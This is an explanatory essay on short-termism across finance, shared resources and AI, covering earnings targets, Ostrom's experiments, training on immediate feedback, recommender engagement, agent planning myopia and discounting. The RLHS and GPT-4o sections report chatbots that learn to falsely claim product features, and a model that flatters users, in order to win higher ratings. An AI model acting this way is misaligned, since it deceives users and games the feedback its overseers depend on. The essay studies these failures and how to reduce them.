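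The executives said in their defence that markets punish even a small miss severely. Investors assume that any healthy company can find a few extra cents, so they take a miss as a sign of hidden trouble. More than three-quarters of those surveyed said that hitting targets helps a manager's reputation outside the company, while only 40 per cent mentioned employees' bonuses. One interviewee said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Graham and colleagues accept that the executives may be choosing as well as they can, given how the market behaves. If so, the problem is closer to a wrong objective than a short horizon, and telling executives to look further ahead would not fix it.

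Only 10.4 per cent of the executives approached took part in the survey, and their answers may differ from what they do. But executives have little reason to invent a habit that reflects badly on them. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) claimed that companies trying to hit earnings targets destroy more value than the high-profile frauds of the time did. Survey answers are better evidence of how common the practice is than of how much value it destroys in total.

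### A shared resource

Investors expect companies to meet their targets and would punish any company that stopped chasing them while the others carried on, which makes it hard for one to stop alone. People who share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems face a similar problem. Each user keeps everything they take but shares the damage with everyone else, so the choice that is best for each user can ruin the resource for all of them.

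*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports laboratory experiments on whether people can escape this trap by talking, punishing one another or both. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) describes the set-up. In each round, eight people received 10 or 25 tokens each and divided them between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared pool whose return per token fell as the group put more in. The group earned most when it put 36 tokens in the pool altogether. If each person maximised their own earnings given what the others did, each would put in 8 tokens, making 64, and the group would earn only 39 per cent of the possible gain.

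A simple formula reproduces these figures. If the group puts X tokens into the pool, let its gain over the safe investment be

$$18X - \tfrac{1}{4}X^2$$

Each token then gains 18 − X/4, which is 9 when X is 36. Suppose a person with 4 of those 36 tokens adds a fifth. The gain per token falls to 8.75, but his own total still rises from 36 to 43.75. He gains 7.75 while the other seven people lose 8 between them, so the group is 0.25 worse off. Everyone has the same incentive to add tokens until each has put in 8, when one more would no longer raise that person's own total.

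In the experiments, groups who could not communicate did even worse than this prediction. They earned 34 per cent of the possible gain with 10 tokens each, and 21 per cent with 25. Talking made a large difference, although the experimenters enforced no promises and each person's choices stayed anonymous. With 10 tokens each, groups who could talk before every round earned 99 per cent. These are the results with 25 tokens each, where the temptation to cheat was greater:

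| What the group could do | Share of possible gain | After paying for punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 21% | – |
| Punish only | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk before every round | 73% | – |
| Talk once, then punish | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to allow punishment | 93% | 90% |

People could pay a fee to fine someone else. Without discussion, they used fines so freely that the group ended up worse off than it would have been with no fines. The last row includes only groups that voted for fines, which may have been more cooperative to begin with.

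Discussion helped people find the best joint strategy, but it also let them make promises, see that most of the group kept them and scold whoever had not. Ostrom cites an experiment by Moir in which participants were simply told which joint strategy would earn the group the most. They changed their behaviour for one round and then reverted. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that talking was also more effective than penalties in a later experiment, in which participants moved figures around a screen to gather tokens.

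The objections to the survey of patience have little force here. Participants played for real money, and overuse reduced everyone's earnings in the same round, so neither impatience nor doubt about the future can explain the overuse. In a real fishery, impatience and overuse of a shared resource occur together. A patient crew that leaves young fish to grow may see another boat catch them, which gives it a good reason to be impatient. Talking may be less effective at preventing overuse in larger groups. Ostrom compares the groups who could not talk to the large, unorganised sets of users who share an international commons, and those users find it far harder to reach an agreement than eight people in a room.

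## What happens when an AI system is trained on immediate reactions?

Developers often train AI systems on people's immediate reactions. People click on a video before they have watched it and rate a chatbot's advice before they have acted on it. These reactions are easy to collect, but they reflect what people expect to happen, which may differ from the actual outcome. Investors similarly judge executives on quarterly earnings, which come out before the results of many of the executives' decisions.

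Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, but none on sale has it. If the chatbot admits this, the shopper leaves with nothing and gives it a middling rating. If it claims that one of them has 8K, the shopper buys it and gives a high rating before discovering the truth at home. A chatbot can therefore earn higher ratings by giving better advice or by raising expectations, and training on those ratings encourages both, even if nobody intends the deception. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it.

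### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in three settings: online shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each, a customer with a particular requirement picks one of three options or none. The chatbot has a list of each option's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask the chatbot.

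The chatbots were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and selected which of two shops' chatbots had given better service. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training in each setting.

They measured the result by "true utility". A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys something that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. For example, if a customer needs 8K and the only two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

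As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. These are the final results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

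An average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement and would have done better to buy nothing. These figures come from training with a reward model. Training directly on the comparisons, a simpler method, also produced negative true utility (−0.51).

The customers in these tests were simulated, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people. Each did one of ten shopping tasks, using either a chatbot trained on immediate feedback or one trained on feedback given after simulated outcomes. They rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and Liang and colleagues counted a return as regret.

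| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings hardly differ, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The first rating correlated significantly with true utility for the second chatbot but not for the one trained on immediate feedback, as Goodhart's law would suggest. The participants chose from a short list of questions, received answers prepared in advance and weren't spending their own money, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a real shop.

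### How simulated outcomes remove the incentive

In ordinary RLHF, evaluators have to guess how useful a response will turn out to be, and they base that guess on beliefs that the response has just shaped. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) removes the need to guess. After the conversation, a "world model" simulates what the customer does and what happens next. A false claim may still persuade the customer to buy the television, but the television still arrives without 8K, and the evaluator sees this outcome before giving feedback.

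Liang and colleagues also worked out how much a simulation can miss by stopping after N steps. If rewards range from r_min to r_max, the later consequences can change the comparison between two responses by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when N is 0, as in ordinary RLHF, and about 1.1 when N is 20.

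The argument holds only if the simulator doesn't treat the chatbot's claims as evidence. If it used the conversation to infer that the television had 8K, the false claim would be rewarded again. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's other mistakes don't encourage deception, because they don't depend on what the chatbot says. Results from using the chatbot's own, less accurate model as the simulator support this.

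A simulator's mistakes can do harm without any deception. Suppose it consistently overestimates how well things go for people who quit their jobs. A chatbot that persuades people to quit would then receive better feedback, even if everything it told them was true. Such errors are unlikely to matter much when the question is whether a television has 8K, because a list of features answers it. There is no such list for careers or marriages, and Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

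What the simulation leaves out can also mislead evaluators. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so the outcome looked fine. To notice the problem, evaluators needed to see the dishwashers the customer didn't buy. When Liang and colleagues gave them full information about every option, satisfaction and true utility matched more closely.

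### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week at the time. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

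The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In a shorter post earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

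OpenAI's checks before release didn't prevent this. The automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. These measured short-term reactions, much as the new reward signal did, so the trial was unlikely to expose that signal's faults.

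This episode is weaker evidence about the cause than the RLHS experiments, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs data. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good.

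### Clicks and viewing time

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos people see, often learn from even quicker reactions. They predict what a user will click on, watch or reply to, and rank content accordingly. A company might do this because attention earns advertising money. But *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that even a platform run purely for its users' benefit can go wrong if it assumes that people who stay longer are happier.

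Their model divides each user into an impulsive self, who reacts only to the item on the screen, and a far-sighted self, who decides whether to visit at all. This is similar to present bias. After each item, there is a probability q that the far-sighted self still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive self, who then carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness" and compare it to the pull of a bowl of potato chips. An item is worth v on average while the far-sighted self still wants more and nothing afterwards, and every item costs W in time she could have spent elsewhere. The expected number of items, T, and the expected net benefit, S, are

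$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items she wants, and the second covers those she views after she would rather have stopped. If S would be negative, she stays away. With v at 2 and W at 1, the formulas give:

| Chance she still wants more (q) | Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
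| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the first four rows, the platform makes its content increasingly moreish. Visits double in length while the benefit to the user falls to nothing, and if the platform goes any further, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the level that maximises viewing always leaves the user with no net benefit. In the last row, she also views ten items, this time because she wants them. The platform can't tell from the length of her visit which kind of content it is showing her.

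The model shows what could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then asked people about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

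Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people tweets that expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary), and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Earlier tests at Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet people wanted the political tweets it picked less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Across all tweets, they slightly preferred the ranking's choices, by 0.06. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to what people wanted from political content, though not from all content.

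Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed based on a person's considered preferences may serve that person better than one based on clicks and still not account for the effects on everyone else. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply without increasing people's exposure to their own side's content. Each feed drew on only about 20 tweets, so a platform with millions to choose from might get different results.

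### Asking again later

Asking people what they want is slower than counting clicks, but Milli and colleagues' participants still answered right after reading. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried asking again later, once people could have used a chatbot's answer. Their browser extension, BITE, asks for a rating after a conversation about something like travel or shopping. If the user later opens an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation, BITE shows the conversation again and asks for a new rating.

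Eight people used BITE for two weeks. Of their 182 recorded conversations, they rated 71 twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed between the two ratings in 40 of the 71 conversations, and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's description, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed.

The fall in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and none of the other four qualities tested changed significantly. With so few people, the study is more a demonstration of the method than a reliable estimate. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had no objective measure of outcomes, so they couldn't rule out hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that a result was obvious all along. Being asked to reflect may also have made people more critical. An email also can't show whether someone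 followed the advice or whether it worked.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes using delayed feedback for advice on relationships, habits and difficult decisions. Its example is someone who keeps asking a chatbot about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. The comforting answer "They're probably just busy" may be reasonable once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the person from facing the truth, even though no single reply looks bad enough to be marked down.

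Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal. The first, which takes the fewest resources, scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty or consider another person's point of view. The second takes more resources and trains a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out, much as V(s′) in Bellman's method represents the value of everything still to come. The third takes the most resources and compares whole conversations by their results, such as whether the person later regretted a decision. They don't report having trained a model on any of these signals.

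The signals that are easier to collect bring back a milder form of the original problem, because a model could learn to produce replies that score well without helping anyone. Even delayed ratings aren't completely safe, because a chatbot that someone talks to every day can influence both their decision and how they judge it. The chatbot could then lower reported regret by persuading people that things had gone well.

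### Measurement and paternalism

A critic of these proposals could say that immediate reactions are flawed but still measure something. A person's well-being a month after a conversation depends on their health, work and many other things, and the advice may account for very little of it. Asking about it also means collecting sensitive information. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult, and propose voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible. They add that developers who optimise for engagement already influence people's long-term welfare without checking the effects.

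The measurement problem is more serious for training than for evaluation. Suppose a new version of a chatbot improves people's later well-being by a tenth of a standard deviation. By the usual statistical formula, a developer would need about 1,600 users on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible before a release for a company with millions of users. Training requires working out which of the thousands of replies made the difference, which is much harder. Anderson and colleagues therefore suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them.

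The other objection is that training for people's long-term good is paternalistic, because someone has to decide what their good is. A user who wants sympathy after an argument may not want a chatbot to coach her on her behaviour. Anderson and colleagues reply that the long-term mode should be optional. Users would choose between an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks a problem through with them and one that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed with users, it would briefly explain why, and they could overrule it or switch modes at any time. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still steer people's choices.

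Making the mode optional addresses much of the objection that it is paternalistic, but also limits how much good it can do. A person who chooses in advance to be challenged may switch the mode off just when the challenge becomes unwelcome. Laibson's savers avoided a similar problem by putting their money where they couldn't quickly get at it. A chatbot could, for example, wait a day before changing modes if the user had agreed to the delay in advance. That would make the mode harder to abandon on impulse, but it would also limit users' freedom to overrule it, which Anderson and colleagues want to protect.

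## Do language-model agents look ahead?

Better feedback can improve what a language model aims for, but the model can still choose badly if it doesn't consider where each action leads. This matters most for language-model agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as searching a database or editing files. Many of them write out reasoning before each action. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that these agents choose greedily, picking the action that looks most plausible now. They argue that better reasoning about the current step isn't enough and that an agent also has to simulate what follows.

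### Traps at the first step

One test of whether agents look ahead uses questions that they answer by following links through Freebase, a large database of facts. Suppose the question is where a film's director studied. The agent should go from the film to its director, then to the director's university. But the film may also link to a university where the crew shot some scenes. That link looks relevant but leads to the wrong answer.

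Wang and colleagues had each agent search a part of the database that was certain to contain a route to the answer, so missing facts couldn't explain a failure. They varied only how the agent chose which links to follow. Single-step choice takes the link with the highest score at the current step. Beam search keeps the eight partial routes with the highest total scores. Lookahead follows each link for two steps before comparing totals. FLARE, the researchers' own planner, simulates many short sequences of future steps before every choice.

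They also labelled some first steps as traps. A trap had to be among the highest-scoring links and lead somewhere much worse than another link would, such as a place from which the agent could no longer reach the answer. These are the averages over three sets of questions:

| | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
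| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

The first step mattered a great deal. The methods did equally well when Wang and colleagues forced agents to start correctly, and they all failed when the researchers forced agents into a trap.

By definition, a trap gets a high score on the same measure that single-step choice follows, so a high trap rate was partly built into the test. The rates therefore don't estimate how often agents blunder in ordinary use. They also don't predict accuracy very well. Beam search chose more traps than single-step choice, yet it got 63.3 per cent of the hardest set of questions right, against 59.8 per cent for single-step choice.

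### How FLARE chooses

Before each action, a language model proposes up to eight candidates. FLARE then simulates 16 futures, each up to three steps long. To decide which action to simulate next, it gives each one a priority:

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)+1}}$$

Q(s,a) is the average score of the simulated futures that included action *a*, N(s) is the number of simulations so far, N(s,a) is the number that included *a*, and c is 1.4. Suppose that after eight simulations one link averages 0.6 over seven tries and another scored 0.4 on its only try. Their priorities are about 1.3 and 1.8, so FLARE tries the second link again, which balances exploring rarely tried links with exploiting those that have scored well.

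A language model scores each simulated route as a whole by comparing it with others. FLARE then passes the score back to every action on the route, which is called value propagation. If the routes through the filming location score 0.2 on average and those through the director score 0.6, FLARE chooses the director, even if the filming location looked better at first. It takes only that one step, then discards the rest of the plan and simulates again from the new position.

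FLARE raised average accuracy on the hardest questions from 59.8 to 71.8 per cent. In five of six comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did better with FLARE than the much stronger GPT-4o did with single-step choice. FLARE's remaining failures came mostly from going in circles or stopping too early.

### Is explicit search necessary?

Wang and colleagues go further and claim that "planning capability cannot be reduced to step-wise reasoning". In their simplest proof, an agent chooses between two actions. The one with the higher step score leads to no reward, and the other leads to a reward of M. A greedy agent picks the higher score and gets 0, and since M can be any size, its loss has no limit. Beam search, which keeps a list of the highest-scoring options, doesn't solve the problem, because enough bad actions with high scores will push the right one off the list.

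The proofs are valid, but they allow the score for each step to be unrelated to later value. By Bellman's principle, an agent whose score includes the value of what follows can choose one step at a time and still act optimally. The proofs therefore show that a bad score produces bad choices, but experiments are needed to determine whether a language model's score is bad.

Lookahead has the same weakness when rewards lie beyond its reach. In a task of H steps where no reward exceeds R_max, Wang and colleagues prove that an agent looking k steps ahead can lose at least

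$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor\frac{H-1}{k+1}\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 21 steps and a lookahead of three, it can miss five of the largest rewards. FLARE's three-step simulations faced little of this problem in the database tests, because one set of questions mostly needed one or two links and another typically needed two to four. FLARE could often simulate the whole route to the answer, which it couldn't do in a task with hundreds of steps.

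A further test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of a home in which an agent has to find and use objects. A standard agent that reasons before each action completed 61.3 per cent of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8 per cent. But a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4 per cent without FLARE's search, a difference of less than one task out of the 200 given to each method. Training can evidently teach a model to take some account of later consequences when choosing each step, so explicit search is useful but not always necessary.

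The models in the database tests also date from 2024, before long written reasoning became standard. Their results can't settle how newer models plan.

### Lookahead that doesn't affect the move

Some newer models do write out possible futures before they act. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether this affects the models' actions in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They had models play a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 36-square grid, and the first to get four in a row wins. They collected 9,696 written reasoning traces from 14 models and used GPT-5 to turn each trace into a tree of the moves the model had considered.

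On average, the models looked 1.78 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. An earlier study estimated that people look four to six moves ahead, but it inferred this from the moves they made, so the comparison is rough. Models that considered more alternatives for their next move won more often. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for this, looking further ahead made no significant difference.

They then tested how far the deeper positions in each tree explained the model's choice. When it is the model's turn, the value of a position s in their formula is

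$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max_{s'} V(s')$$

Here h(s) scores the position itself, using patterns such as three in a row, and s′ is a position that could follow it. On the opponent's turn, the formula uses the lowest value among the following positions instead of the highest. At γ = 0, only the position immediately after the model's move counts, and at γ = 1, the scores come entirely from the final positions in the lines of play the model wrote out. The γ that best fitted the moves was close to 0 for every model analysed.

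Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had the models choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32 to 60 per cent of turns. When they restored only the passages about that move and its immediate effects, the choice changed in 2.5 to 4.5 per cent of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered that rate by at most 2.1 percentage points.

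This is more direct evidence of myopia than the trap rates, because the models chose their own moves and the deletions tested what influenced those moves. But it comes from one game, and it leaves out leading commercial models whose developers publish only summaries of their reasoning. Ignoring deeper positions may also be sensible if the model predicts them badly. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility, citing the finding by Jiang and colleagues that planners with inaccurate models of their environment do better with shorter horizons.

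Larger models don't seem to gain much depth when they have to plan without writing out the steps. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 could plan only one step further than the much older GPT-4o. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 reached seven steps, but it still failed on deeper problems.

### Long tasks and deep plans

Despite these limits, agents now complete long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction lowered recent models' figures by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

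METR calls this length a "time horizon", but it doesn't measure how far ahead a model considers consequences. A chess puzzle that takes a person two minutes might require looking six moves ahead. A program might take a person 16 hours to write, yet an agent can build it in small parts, testing each one and fixing mistakes as it goes. An agent can therefore have a long METR time horizon and still plan only a few steps ahead.

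METR's results count against the idea that agents reasoning step by step must fail as tasks get longer. They are less reassuring about tasks where an agent can make mistakes it can't undo, such as the dead ends in ALFWorld.

### Patience and deadlines

An agent may foresee a later reward and still give it little weight, so patience needs a separate test. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports how small Qwen models did on a 27-question test that psychologists use to measure impatience. The hyperbolic discount rate, k, was about 0.013 for people and three to eight times lower for the models. If k is measured per day, a reward of 100 in 30 days would be worth about 72 now to a typical person and between 88 and 95 to the models.

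The models' patience doesn't show that they have better judgment than people. People can have good reasons to want money sooner, such as debt, that don't apply to a model answering a questionnaire. The models' patience was also unstable. A model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) became more biased towards the present when it wrote out its reasoning first, while one with 8 billion became more patient.

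A second test asked whether models would reject an option that paid too late. The model chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. With a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The study's main model, Qwen3-4B, still picked the ten-year option 47 to 53 per cent of the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order in which the options appeared, and the size of the larger sum made almost no difference.

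Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran the same test on 29 other models. Several frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose coherently 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The Claude models also reached this level, although the smaller ones relied on a simple rule that failed with longer deadlines. Not all language models therefore show the failure, but a model can score highly on a few deadlines with a method that may fail on others.

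Qwen3-4B failed despite having information about time. Its internal activity arranged time spans in order from seconds to centuries, and a simple classifier could use that activity to tell short-term from long-term choices with up to 99.2 per cent accuracy. As with the board game, the model represented something about the future that had little influence on its choice. The researchers could also alter its preference directly by adding a pattern to its internal activity, which raised the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4, but adding the pattern more strongly made its writing worse.

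Prompts can also shift a model's preference between earlier and later rewards. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) measured how much a model's choices changed between prompts that favoured the future and prompts that favoured the present. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future, but only partly adapted their choices to the identity and location of the person they were deciding for.

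In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models followed basic rules of rational choice, such as ranking options consistently, more often when they reasoned before answering. But when a prompt told them to feel mild fear, they refused every gamble. A discount rate measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same model will behave with another.

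### Sharing a fishery

An agent that shares a resource has to consider both the future and the other users. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of this problem. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that in each run, five agents based on the same language model privately decide how much to take each month, and what they leave then regrows. In 2024, even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by 22 per cent. Prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource last four months longer.

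In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, though none of the strongest available by then. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 fish, and each needs 7 per round. After each catch, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the agents take only the 35 they need, the other 65 can refill the lake. If they take 60 per round, the stock recovers to only 80 after the first round and 40 after the second, and the third catch empties the lake.

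In some runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A run succeeded if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved:

| Conditions | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| The lake can always feed everyone | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| The lake shrinks, and agents must save early | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| The lake shrinks too far to feed everyone | 0.0% | 2.5% |

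The improvement in the top row is suggestive, but it wasn't statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. The middle row is the most direct test of foresight, because the lake's limit falls to 65 and agents can survive only if they save part of their earlier catch. Only 2 of 40 runs succeeded under either system. But there were no fish to spare over the 12 rounds, so even agents that foresaw the shortage could fail after a small mistake.

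When the lake couldn't feed everyone, agents often proposed a law to remove a member and then voted it down. Rehm repeated the vote on one such law under different conditions. It passed 8 per cent of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. This resembles people's willingness to accept a harm if it comes later. But the delayed version also didn't name the agent to be removed, so the delay may not explain the difference.

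Poor foresight can't be the only reason agents overuse resources. *Cooperate or Collapse* suggested that they do so because they can't simulate the long-term effects of greed. But in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), where one agent had more power than the rest, models calculated almost perfectly how much of a resource would remain after everyone had taken their share. Their scores on such tests were only weakly related to how long the resource lasted, and how much the dominant agent took mattered far more. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which uses newer models in a simulation of a shared electricity reserve, also treats self-defeating overuse as a failure of coordination. This fits Moir's experiment, in which knowing the best joint strategy didn't stop people's overuse for long.

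### Running a business

Business simulations test whether an agent can keep making sensible decisions over a long period. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Each task is simple, but agents often did worse as the run went on. That result dates from early 2025, when METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about an hour, so it may not hold for newer models. Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a full year, and in a competitive version several agents each run their own machine.

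A poor result in such a simulation doesn't necessarily mean that the agent was short-sighted. One agent may lose money because it forgets last week's order and buys the same stock again, while another fails to plan and sells out of a popular drink before reordering. Both may finish the year with the same amount of money. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending simulation, makes a similar point about final results, so it also tracks how agents perform at individual sites and over time.

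## How should an artificial agent discount its own future rewards?

The designer of a learning agent chooses its discount factor γ. A designer might set γ below 1 because later rewards matter less. For example, a trading program for a firm that borrows at 5 per cent should value next year's profit at about 95 per cent of this year's. A designer might also set γ below 1 because a lower γ makes learning easier, even if later rewards matter just as much.

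*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two mathematical reasons for discounting. A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the total reward finite in a task that never ends. It also guarantees that Bellman's method converges on the right values, because each round of calculation multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, an error of 10 shrinks to 1 within 22 rounds. At γ = 0.99 this can take 230 rounds, and at γ = 1 the error may never shrink.

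A γ chosen for convenience still changes what the agent does. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), which calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack", gives an example in which the five steps to a goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying put costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, reaching the goal costs 15 and the cost of staying put is infinite. At γ = 0.9, reaching the goal costs 11.4 and staying put costs only 10, so the agent stays put. It heads for the goal only if γ is above about 0.92.

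### The effective horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. It gives a rough idea of how many steps ahead the agent looks:

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight at 100 steps | Weight at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 90% | 37% |

At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has to be about 23,000 times as large as an immediate one to have the same discounted value. But 37 per cent of the total weight still lies beyond the effective horizon of 100 steps, so the horizon isn't a sharp cut-off.

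The discount factor γ also applies per step, not per second. A robot that acts ten times a second with γ at 0.99 has an effective horizon of ten seconds. If an engineer makes it act 100 times a second without changing γ, its horizon falls to one second. Keeping the horizon at ten seconds would require raising γ to about 0.999.

### Which weights keep plans consistent

Strotz's proof that only a constant discount rate keeps plans stable assumes that a benefit's weight depends only on how far away it is. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, dropped this assumption and let the weights change as the agent gets older. They proved that an agent's plans are consistent in every environment exactly when

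$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

Here d_t^k is the weight that the agent gives at step k to a reward at step t, and α_k is the same for every t. The agent may scale all its remaining weights by the same factor but may not change their proportions. If its first plan gives steps 2, 3 and 4 weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, at step 2 it may use 5, 4 and 1, but not 5, 3 and 2.

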